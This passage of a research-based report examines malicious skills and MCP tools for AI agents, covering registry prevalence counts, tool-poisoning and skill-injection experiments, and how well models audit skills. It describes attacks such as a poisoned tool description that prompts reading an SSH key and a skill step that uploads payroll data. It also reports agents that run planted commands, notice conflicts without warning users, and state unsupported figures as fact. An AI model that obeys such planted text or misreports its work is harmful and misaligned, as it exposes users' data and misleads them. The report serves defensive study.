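| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | ClawHub, first weeks | not given | skills it analysed | about 17% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | 824 | more than 10,700 | just under 8% |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub, all skills ever listed | at least 1,184 | total not given | unclear |
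| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, 2026 | 400 | 150,108 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two catalogues, January 2026 | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| The same skills, relabelled by Yang and colleagues | Two catalogues, January 2026 | 95 | 98,380 | 0.10% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from where people looked. ClawHub let strangers publish directly to users of an assistant that often had access to their email and files, and one campaign filled it with near-identical skills. Liu and colleagues collected no skills from ClawHub and finished collecting in January, when the campaign had barely begun, so their low figure isn't evidence against Koi's high one.

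The date of a count matters because the hub was growing so fast. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026 and nearly 50,000 about 90 days later. Even if all of Antiy's 1,184 malicious skills had stayed online, they would have been about 2.4% of the hub by April. Counts of the main campaign differed even within a week. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) counted more than 230 skills up to 1 February, while OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* counted a group of 386 from 31 January to 2 February and another of 28 just before it.

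Researchers also treat copies differently. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. It makes sense to remove copies when counting different attacks, but to include them when estimating the risk to the bookkeeper browsing a hub, because each copy is another chance to pick a bad skill.

Some low counts mainly reflect how much time reviewers had. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats to the skill ecosystem, confirmed only 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, because its researchers couldn't manually review everything their scanner had flagged.

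Many of the people who publish these numbers also sell protection. Koi's post ends by promoting its own scanner, and Invariant Labs recommends its own security software. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever sells monitoring for agents and that its post is partly an advertisement. This is a reason for caution about figures only the company can see, such as Forever's estimate that about half its customers run agents in the Downloads folder. The conflict of interest matters less for Koi's count, since Koi published the names of all 341 skills. Academics also have an interest in high counts, because a new detector looks more useful if it finds a lot.

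The totals in the table cover only skills on public registries. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that Island Technology found thousands of malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills and MCP servers, which agents could find without using a registry. It remains unclear how often real MCP servers have poisoned descriptions or how many AGENTS.md files attackers have planted.

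### Listings and installs

The share of listings that are malicious would be the right number for an agent that picked skills at random. People don't choose that way. For a typical user, it is more useful to know what share of installs are malicious:

share of installs = installs of malicious skills ÷ installs of all skills

The malicious share of listings can be very different from the malicious share of installs. In a hypothetical hub with 10,000 skills, where honest skills average 500 installs each, 100 malicious skills averaging five installs each would make up 1% of listings but only 0.01% of installs. If the hub instead had a single malicious skill with 300,000 installs, that skill would make up 0.01% of listings and nearly 6% of installs.

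Some malicious skills seem to attract few users, while others attract many. Many of the ClawHavoc skills were copies with random letters at the end of their names, which few people would look for. By contrast, Levi's *ClawHub supply chain attack* describes nine malicious skills from one attacker that together had about 6,880 downloads. The fake Paperclip skills were on the trending list the day they turned malicious, and several eventually showed close to 300,000 installs each. The whole family passed 1.7 million installs, though it would make up a very small share of all listings.

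Zenity Labs warns that the 1.7 million installs do not represent separate users, because the counter includes repeated installs and installs of related skills. Some installs may also not have led to theft, since someone who already had Paperclip running might never have caused an agent to open the setup guide. The number of victims could be a small fraction of 1.7 million, and nobody has published a good estimate.

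If a firm installs 20 skills at random and 0.1% of skills are malicious, the chance of installing at least one malicious skill is about 2%. At ClawHub's rate of 12%, it is about 92%. A firm that chooses popular skills from known authors should do better than either figure suggests, although the Paperclip copies show that popularity is poor evidence of safety.

Even a 2% chance of a bad skill is worth some effort to reduce, because a single one can take every password on a computer. Public skills are therefore worth auditing, mostly because one attack can steal so much. On ClawHub in February 2026, bad skills were common enough to justify auditing for that reason alone. The case is weaker for a skill that the firm's own staff wrote and nobody else can edit, and an agent that knows where a skill came from has good reason to take that into account.

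## Whether agents notice a bad tool and say so

The third premise in the case for auditing requires an agent to notice a bad tool while working on something else, without being asked to check. In experiments so far, agents have rarely warned anyone. Some miss the problem, while others mention it in their reasoning and carry on anyway.

Before the bookkeeper can hear about the upload step, the agent has to notice something odd, such as an outside address in a task about totals, and judge that the address is a threat and not just a quirk of the skill. It then has to change course, by skipping the upload or looking into it, and tell the bookkeeper.

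The payroll can also stay safe without most of this. If the agent overlooks the upload step and just adds up the columns, the salaries never leave the computer, and a test that records only whether the attack succeeded would give this careless agent full marks.

### Hostile instructions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case they added one poisoned tool to the list the model saw, then made an ordinary request, such as creating a new file. The poisoned tool's description might contain an instruction to read a private SSH key before any file operation, supposedly as a security check. The attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out that instruction.

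Across 20 model settings, attacks using poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. In most failed attacks, the model just did what the user had asked. It may have seen through the trick, or it may never have connected the tool's description with the request. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which hardly suggests caution. Wang, Gao and colleagues counted these attacks as failures because they weren't stealthy.

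Attacks that altered a detail of a requested action, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks that added an extra action, such as reading the key. Reasoning made some models more vulnerable. Attacks on Qwen3-8b, a small model, succeeded 14.0% of the time with reasoning off and 41.8% with it on. The researchers attribute this to more capable models being better at following instructions, including an attacker's. All these models are now out of date, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

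An experiment from August 2026 comes closer to the payroll case. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues took 471 shell commands from a library that security teams use to imitate real attackers. Six language models wrote innocent-sounding descriptions of the commands, and the researchers put each command and its description into a skill file as a mandatory "preflight" step. They then asked two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in the same folder. The request told the agents to review the available skills first and to work non-interactively, so they had little opportunity to ask questions. The harness approved every action automatically.

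In 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI went along with the planted step 95.5% to 96.1% of the time and Qwen Code 71.6% to 74.0%, depending on how the researchers counted disputed cases. An agent explicitly recognised the danger and declined in only 112 runs (1.99%). The table covers the runs in which the agent did not go along.

| What the agent did | Gemini CLI (111 runs) | Qwen Code (732 runs) |
|---|---|---|
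| Never mentioned the step | 39.6% | 51.5% |
| Mentioned it, but neither committed to it nor refused | 45.0% | 25.4% |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Recognised an attack and declined | 15.3% | 13.0% |

Even the runs that ended safely therefore seldom involved a judgment about safety. Qwen Code declined the step 74 times because it seemed off-task, remarking in one case that system timers weren't relevant to a simple search engine. The same habit would protect the payroll, since adding up salaries doesn't require an upload, and the agent wouldn't have to recognize an attack. But an agent that considers a step merely unnecessary has little reason to report it. Qwen Code also went along with only 38.5% of commands that send data elsewhere, as the payroll upload does, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

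"Went along" means that the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had. Yang, Fu and colleagues could verify that a command had run in only one case, which they attribute to a restrictive sandbox and a limit of 120 seconds per run. Three small language models judged the transcripts by majority vote, but on Qwen Code they agreed no more often than chance. One model's labels alone would have given Qwen Code a rate of 22.4%, and another's 94.8%. One of the researchers then labelled 240 transcripts by hand, most of them disputed, and the resulting estimates were 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9% for Qwen Code. Gemini CLI's rate is therefore fairly reliable as a measure of stated intent, while Qwen Code's could be about five points too high or too low.

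The 1.99% figure is less certain than it looks. One person sorted the refusals, and only among runs in which the agent hadn't gone along with the step, so the count would miss an agent that called the command dangerous but agreed to run it anyway. Some of the commands, such as stopping a logging service, look like routine administration, and a sensible reader could let them pass. That can't fully explain the low figure, because Gemini CLI also agreed to 87.9% of the commands meant to disrupt systems or destroy data.

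### What system cards measure

Gemini CLI and Qwen Code were not running the strongest models of 2026. The main public evidence on those models is in system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. They cover prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to control a model through text it reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August. Malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool responses succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version of the model, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When the attack came directly from the user, Sol failed about 0.05% of the time.

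OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, a model it built to find such weaknesses. One of GPT-Red's techniques worked more than 95% of the time on the older GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on Sol. GPT-Red also got an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It also lists "prompt injection robustness" among the things it tested for Claude Opus 5.

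An attack success rate is rightly called a measure of robustness, because it shows how often a model resists an attack, not whether it recognizes one. A model that overlooks the hidden instruction gets the same score as one that notices it and says nothing, or one that stops to warn the user. The measure makes sense for developers, who care most about whether the attack works, but it doesn't show whether the bookkeeper would ever learn that the skill was malicious.

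Low rates on these tests also do not mean that the same models would reject a malicious skill. A model can learn to ignore every command in a web page, but it is supposed to follow most of what a skill contains, so this training may do little to make it doubt an installed skill. Forever Security's planted AGENTS.md files succeeded against Codex, which fits this explanation.

OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than Sol. In those requests, the user wants something harmful, such as help with fraud, whereas the bookkeeper's request is innocent and the harm comes from the skill. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

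### Wrong answers

When a tool returns a wrong answer, the agent has to notice that the answer itself is doubtful, since there is no hostile command to resist. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by giving 14 models three tools and altering what the tools returned.

The first tool was a web search for answering 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong but plausible answer, often one that had once been correct. For a question about the German chancellor, the results named Olaf Scholz, who had left office. The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate language model that summarised documents on request. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The third tool was a code executor for arithmetic. The researchers scaled every number it printed up or down by a factor of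 up to two, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

On average, the models repeated the wrong content in their final answers 68.0% of the time with search, 40.1% with the sub-agent and 35.5% with the code executor.

People give agents tools to provide information the model lacks, so some of this reliance is reasonable. Yang, Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool. Models still gave the tool's wrong answer to 56.4% of these with search, 26.8% with the sub-agent and 33.5% with the code executor. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II when given the altered search results. OpenAI's models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the executor's wrong number on roughly half of those.

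Models checked plausibility to some extent. When the search results gave an answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. Models adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time. The skill with the two-year-old exchange rates is closest to the plausible case, because its rates were once right and still look like exchange rates.

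More capable models did somewhat better but still often adopted the wrong answer. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so between 48.9% and 59.3% of the time. On the questions they had answered correctly without searching, the range was 33.3% to 40.0%. These rates are rough because each model attempted each question only once. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 33.3% could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

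The search test was hard because the researchers removed the correct answer from the results, so an agent that kept searching would never have found a source that contradicted them. Its only contrary evidence was its own memory, and a model whose memory is months old should often believe the news instead. That reason doesn't apply to facts that never change, yet models gave up correct answers to questions about them 53.9% of the time.

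Arithmetic doesn't change either, and here the agents could have checked. The executor altered every number it printed, so an agent could have exposed the fault by asking it to print a number the agent already knew. Someone who accepts Hume's view of testimony would test an unfamiliar tool this way. However, the agents had instructions to use the executor, and some may have taken this to mean that they should report whatever it returned.

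The errors also added up when a task needed two tools. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation, much as the payroll agent might look up an exchange rate before computing a total. They got more than 98% of these tasks right when both tools worked. When both tools returned wrong values, accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from a web search.

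### Noticing without telling

When the agents passed on wrong output from search or the code executor, they warned the user in only 4.2% of those answers. More than half of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of the search answers where it adopted the wrong content. The rate for the other 13 models together was 1.5%.

Agents often seem to notice bad output even when they don't warn the user. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned wrong output, which suggests that the models detected a problem. Their reasoning gives more direct evidence. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B passed on a wrong number from the executor in 355 runs with plausible errors. Its final reasoning mentioned some conflict in 312 of those runs and the correct answer in 259, but it never warned the user. A larger Qwen model mentioned a conflict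 in 166 of 173 such runs and warned the user in 12.

These counts probably overstate how often the models suspected the tool. The label "conflict" also covers remarks about formatting and rounding, and in a check on search runs, the researchers' automated judge flagged somewhat more conflicts than human readers did. Mentions of the correct answer are stronger evidence that a model noticed the problem. With search, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in only 50% to 59% of runs and the correct answer in 18% to 29%, so there the agents more often failed to detect the problem at all.

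OpenAI's models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4% to 15% of runs. But OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the models may have noticed conflicts as often as the Qwen models did without the summaries showing it. Google also releases only summaries, and Yang, Song and colleagues had only eight usable ones from its two models for the code executor.

The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to examine three models. Just after the first result from the code executor, the probes could tell wrong output from correct output almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 to 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Information about the error was therefore present inside the models, but this doesn't show that the models were using it. The reversed signs may also have made some errors easy to detect.

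To test whether this information could affect behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity in the direction associated with wrong output. The models then generally adopted fewer wrong numbers, but only Qwen3-30B also gave more correct answers. With the strongest push, all three models made more mistakes even when the executor was working properly.

The models also rejected wrong numbers far more often when the numbers didn't come from a tool call. In a comparison of six models, they adopted the executor's wrong output 40.2% of the time when they had called the tool themselves, 1.8% of the time when the same output appeared as something the user had provided, and 3.8% of the time when it appeared under a heading that presented it as background material. So the models could reject these numbers. Perhaps an agent that has just run a calculation treats the result as its own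 work, or as the answer its instructions require. The comparison can't settle this, because the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange was structured.

The effect appeared only with the code executor. Models adopted false search results about as often from the user (77.4%) as from a tool (75.4%), and the source made similarly little difference for false summaries. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but it may have only an uncertain memory to check a search result against.

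So in arithmetic, the agents often noticed a conflict but still used the tool's figure and didn't tell the user about the problem. A bookkeeper who read only the final answer would see a total with no warning, even though the agent's reasoning sometimes contained the right figure and an explanation of why the tool's looked wrong.

### Tools that fail partway

A tool can also fail and leave the agent with only part of what it needs. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. Four agents attempted 30 tasks, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Llama-3.1-8B recovered and gave a correct answer in 18.9% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 did so in 67.6%.

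The other runs were split between those where the agent gave no result or admitted that it couldn't get the data (37.1% of all runs) and those where it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact (17.3%). The rate of wrong or unsupported answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave these answers more than three times as often, so an agent that is good at getting around faults isn't necessarily good at admitting when it has failed.

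The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents gave a false answer 15.3% of the time and failed honestly 78.1% of the time. When a tool returned incomplete or degraded data with no error message, they gave a false answer 38.3% of the time. In one run, an agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

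Kaynar and colleagues call these answers fabrications, which is a harsh word for some of them. The agent that reported $32,000 invented nothing. It added up its rows correctly but wrongly assumed that it had all of them. Their term for the process, silent ingestion, fits better, because the agent accepts damaged data the first time it sees it and then bases its answer on that data.

To check that the returned content caused the false answers, the researchers kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. In 91% of the runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

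When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Reasoning also made the Qwen3 models in the overreliance experiment less likely to adopt plausible wrong output from all three tools. In *MCPTox*, however, reasoning made models easier to attack. These results make sense if reasoning lets a model compare data with what it already knows, but also makes it more thorough in following instructions it has accepted.

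### When deferring to a tool is reasonable

An agent that always agrees with its tool may still be performing as well as it can. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models as agents that sorted scientific papers into 40 subjects. The agents could call a graph neural network trained to predict a paper's subject from its text and citation links. The largest model's answer matched the network's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. Agreement increased with model size, from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion.

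The program also offered a score meant to flag predictions that were probably wrong. In 83% of cases the agent made exactly one call, read the predicted subject and never looked at the score. The agents clearly failed to check, though their instructions had told them to consult their tools before answering.

Wang and Vemuri describe the agent's copying of its tool as blind deference, but their accuracy figures partly justify it. On papers whose citation links were mostly to other subjects, the tool was right 30% of the time, and the largest model without any tool was right 16% of the time. On papers linked mostly to their own subject, the tool scored 71% and the unaided model 42%. The agent therefore did much better by copying the tool than it would have by ignoring it.

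The agent could have done better still by choosing when to disagree. An ideal selector that picked among the agent's answer with the tool, its answer without it, and the answer of an agent with a different tool would have gained 12 to 22 percentage points. But Wang and Vemuri couldn't build such a selector. They estimated that using the usual signs of uncertainty, such as the program's confidence, would recover at most about a third of that gain. So in many cases the agent may have had no good way of knowing that the tool was wrong.

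The payroll agent's options also depend on whether it can check the tool's output. If it can add up the columns itself, it has no excuse for passing on a total it knows to be wrong. If a remote service returns tax codes that the agent can't look up anywhere else, the agent can say they are unverified, but it would be foolish to replace them with guesses.

### What instructions can change

Most of the agents in these experiments had no instructions for handling a doubtful tool, which may explain part of the problem. Yang, Song and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six models. In each table cell, the first figure is how often the models adopted wrong tool output, and the second is their accuracy when the output was correct.

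| Extra instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare output with prior knowledge and the task | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify conflicting output with more tool calls | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

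With search and the sub-agent, the models adopted the fewest wrong results when told to compare output with what they knew, but they also rejected some correct output. For search, this instruction prevented 7.8 adoptions per hundred wrong results and lost 3.3 correct answers per hundred correct results. If an avoided error and a lost correct answer matter equally, the instruction is worthwhile only when at least about 30% of search results are wrong, and few people would keep using a search tool with that error rate. The instruction to verify reduced adoption less for search and the sub-agent but did not lower accuracy with any tool, so it is the better default when extra calls add little expense.

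The instruction to report conflicts hardly changed how often agents adopted the tool's answer. But its main purpose was to get agents to warn the user, and an agent that gives the tool's answer with a clear warning has done much of what the bookkeeper needs.

Labeling search results as low-reliability had a small effect, reducing adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training didn't do much better. The most successful method, which rewarded models for preferring answers that resisted wrong output, reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and that reduction came with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy when the results were correct.

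In the experiments with failing tools, Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. The instruction reduced the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly where the tool had returned an explicit error. When the data was incomplete, the rate didn't fall (it went from 38% to 40%), because agents can't report a gap they haven't noticed.

They also had a stronger model watch the agent and used ordinary code to check whether the figures in the agent's answer appeared in, or followed from, the tools' output. This monitor reduced false answers to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. It helped much less with incomplete data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor began its step-by-step supervision only after an error appeared, and a shortened table produces no error. A total computed from half the rows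 also passes the code check, because it follows from the rows the agent received.

A general instruction to report anything suspicious is easy for the bookkeeper to add and probably worth including, but it works only if the agent notices something. If the agent were told to audit the skill before first using it, it would only have to judge the upload step correctly, without having to become suspicious on its own.

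## How well models review code and configuration for security

Models can judge skills fairly well when asked. In a November 2026 comparison of six detectors, the best one caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. Results have been much worse with other models and other collections of skills. In many of the failures, the model found the malicious part but judged it unimportant.

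Auditing can mean looking for vulnerabilities, judging whether an author meant harm, or checking settings, and a model that is good at one may be poor at another. The payroll upload, for instance, works as its author intended, so a reviewer who looked only for vulnerabilities would pass it. A permission setting that lets every skill contact any address may be sensible for one user and dangerous for another.

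### Six detectors and 1,477 skills

For the November comparison, Yang and colleagues assembled 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven collections. They tested six detectors. Public hubs use four of them, and the other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, come from the wider community. ClawHub-Mod and skillscan-security only match fixed rules, such as a pattern for commands that read password files. The other four can use a language model, and they ran each of these with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026.

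The closest match to the bookkeeper's agent is skill-vetter, which is itself a skill. The researchers had Claude Code follow skill-vetter's instructions with each of the three models. Claude Code could read and search files but couldn't run code or go online.

The table gives each detector's recall (the share of malicious skills it caught) and false positive rate (the share of harmless skills it blocked). Where a detector other than skill-vetter uses a model, the row shows the model that gave it the best overall score.

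| Detector | Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skillspector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | None | 36.1% | 12.0% |
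| ClawHub-Mod | None | 7.4% | 0.0% |

With rules alone, skill-scanner caught about a third of the malicious skills, but it caught at least 88% when a language model also read them. ClawHub-Mod, the hub's own rule engine, never blocked a harmless skill but let through more than 90% of the malicious ones.

The more expensive model was not a better auditor. Following the same skill-vetter procedure, GPT-5.4 caught 16 more malicious skills than Qwen3.6 but also blocked 145 more harmless ones. GPT-5.4 cost about 51 cents per skill and Qwen3.6 roughly a tenth of a cent, and both took a little over a minute.

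Most of GPT-5.4's false alarms seem to have come from its instructions. Yang and colleagues added two passages to skill-vetter, one warning against common reasons for dismissing a real attack and the other describing harmless behaviour that resembles an attack. They tested both versions on new skills from the same sources. In one set of 150 harmless skills, GPT-5.4 blocked an average of 66 with the original instructions and 9 with the longer ones. It also missed 6 of the 150 malicious skills instead of 11. So GPT-5.4 could already tell most of the harmless skills from the malicious ones, and a bookkeeper who wants a useful audit should word the request carefully.

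The 93% figure doesn't hold for every kind of attack. On SkillSafetyBench, a collection the researchers hadn't used in designing the new, longer instructions, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, and the longer instructions didn't help. GPT-5.4, which had looked worse in the main test, missed about 52 with the original instructions and 32 with the longer ones.

Researchers had written nearly three quarters of the malicious skills in the main test, and results on real skills were less consistent. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 caught all 148 malicious skills in one real-world set but only 66.3% of the 95 in another. Its scores on the second set imply that it also blocked about half of the 34 harmless skills. Those 34 were hard cases because Liu and colleagues had labelled them all malicious in their earlier survey. Across three runs of skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 on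 the second set, the verdict changed for a third of the skills.

The test was also easier than real auditing in one respect, because Yang and colleagues left out skills they had classed as risky or suspicious, whose authors' intent was unclear. The bookkeeper's agent has to judge those skills too.

### Why detectors block harmless skills

Yang and colleagues read up to three findings behind each wrongful block, 2,790 in all, and sorted them by cause. The most common cause, at 36%, was access to credentials or to files on the user's computer. Nearly half of the findings in this group concerned ordinary use of a service. For example, one blocked skill made phone calls for the user through a company called ClawCall. The detector flagged the skill for sending an access key to ClawCall, but ClawCall had issued that key and the skill uses it to log in.

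Another 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as a script that runs shell commands. In more than half of those cases, the command used only the user's input or fixed values, so an outsider could not exploit it. Detectors also flagged mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour (12%), text that sounded like an attempt to take over the agent (10%), and software installation (9%). In one skill, the words "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" only meant that the agent should continue to the next stage of a job.

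In these cases the detector had usually found a real feature of the skill but misjudged its purpose. An agent that knows its task may do better, because the user's request often makes the purpose of an upload or a login clear. A list of warning signs is less helpful, since benign skills show many of the same signs. One skillscan-security rule, which looks for undeclared network access, matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. The rule detected a skill that uploaded customer data, much as the payroll skill uploads salaries, but rated the problem only medium, so the skill passed. Blocking every match would have rejected nearly a third of the benign skills as well.

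About 6% of the findings arose because the detector couldn't inspect something, often missing code. Such a gap is a reason for uncertainty, not evidence of an attack. But a reviewer that leaves cases undecided can look better than it is if its score ignores them. *Beyond F1* (2026), a study of scanners for the files that store AI models, found that the scanner ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict but gave one for only 67 of 135 groups of files. Another scanner, ModelAudit, had the opposite fault, raising a security warning about all 50 harmless control groups.

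### Threats that the model found and dismissed

Across its three models, skill-vetter passed skills labelled malicious 177 times. It detected the malicious content in 151 of those cases but passed the skill anyway, and it missed the content in only 16. The other 10 cases involved skills that Yang and colleagues concluded were mislabelled in the original collections.

The most common excuse, in 92 cases, was that the skill's folder contained no program that carried out the attack. The malicious part was a written instruction, such as one telling the user to download and run something. This reasoning fails for a skill because an agent can carry out a written instruction as readily as a script. A reviewer using it would pass the original payroll skill, whose upload step is one English sentence.

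In 20 cases, skill-vetter classed deception as a quality issue, for example when a skill told the agent to favour one vendor in its evaluations. In another 20, it found no direct harm. One of those skills changed the address the computer would use for future software downloads, and skill-vetter flagged that this could bring in tampered packages but didn't reject the skill. In the last 19 cases, it recommended installing the skill once someone had fixed the problem.

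AI-Infra-Guard similarly dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses, most often because it judged the problem out of scope. It let one skill pass because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions rather than text an attacker might have written, a mistake the rules on authority are meant to prevent.

These misses would matter less if the agent only had to flag problems. The study counts advice to install a skill after removing a dangerous step as a failure, but that advice would still alert the bookkeeper to the step. An agent that reported every serious finding, whatever its verdict, would have caught many of the attacks that skill-vetter let through, but it would also have reported more harmless behaviour.

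Other misses had simpler causes. In 39 cases, skill-scanner's model never saw the skill's instructions because they exceeded a size limit.

### Attacks in a tool's code

Attacks in skills are often written in plain language, whereas an MCP server's attack may be in its code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,300 small malicious tools covering 13 kinds of harm, such as stealing files, deleting records and tying up the processor. They then inserted this code into 5,727 real tools from public catalogues, placing it where it would run whenever an agent called the tool. In a sample of 130 altered tools, all still worked as advertised.

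VirusTotal, a service that combines many conventional antivirus scanners, missed at least 98% of the altered tools for every kind of harm. Two of the three scanners designed for agent tools, which use language models to read code and descriptions, did better. Cisco's MCP Scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard each flagged about 37% of the altered tools, averaged over the 13 kinds of harm. Cisco's scanner flagged under 1% of the code repositories containing harmless tools, but Tencent's flagged 38%, so its warnings were almost no help in telling altered tools from harmless ones.

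Combining all six scanners in the study gave the highest accuracy, 81.4%, but the combination flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories. The test contained roughly six malicious tools for every harmless repository, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. Cisco's scanner caught 80% of the altered tools that sent a local file to another address, the attack closest to the payroll upload, and AI-Infra-Guard caught 51%. Cisco's scanner caught none of the tools that inserted false records into a database.

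Some of these misses are defensible. To keep the experiment safe, Hu and colleagues had the malicious code send stolen data to an address on the same computer, add a made-up person to a test database or delete a particular log file. A careful reviewer could take any of these for normal behaviour. The results are therefore stronger evidence of too many false alarms than of an inability to recognise theft. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the supposedly harmless tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing malicious.

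The hidden-script version of the payroll skill is harder to review because the reviewer has to read the instructions and the code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar skill for editing PowerPoint files. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script after the last edit, but the script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. The instructions make this step look routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer can detect the deception only by comparing the promised backup with the actual upload.

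Two rule-based detectors judged this skill safe. Three that relied on a language model either judged it safe or gave answers that varied with the model used. AI-Infra-Guard and skillspector flagged it, though their reports included some wrong or irrelevant evidence. Zhao and colleagues' own detector consistently identified the upload. It translates each written step into a line of simplified Python, joins those lines to the script's code, and traces where sensitive data goes.

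### Rules, small models and home advantage

Fixed rules work best on attacks that leave a recognisable trace in code. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector from such rules and tested it on 266 malicious skills they had made. It caught 93% of those that stole data, 42% of those that manipulated the agent through written instructions, and none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. A command that deletes a project folder looks the same whether the author is tidying up or doing damage. When Chen and colleagues scored about 138,000 real skills, the highest scorers were mostly legitimate security tools.

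Models and rules miss somewhat different threats. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 run some of the malicious skills. It remarked on a threat in 84% of those that launched a hidden program, while the rules caught 42%. The rules did better on code concealed inside other data, catching 93% to Claude's 56%. Claude's figures are generous, because an answer counted if it contained a word such as "credential" or "warning", and Claude refused outright in only about 11% of its runs.

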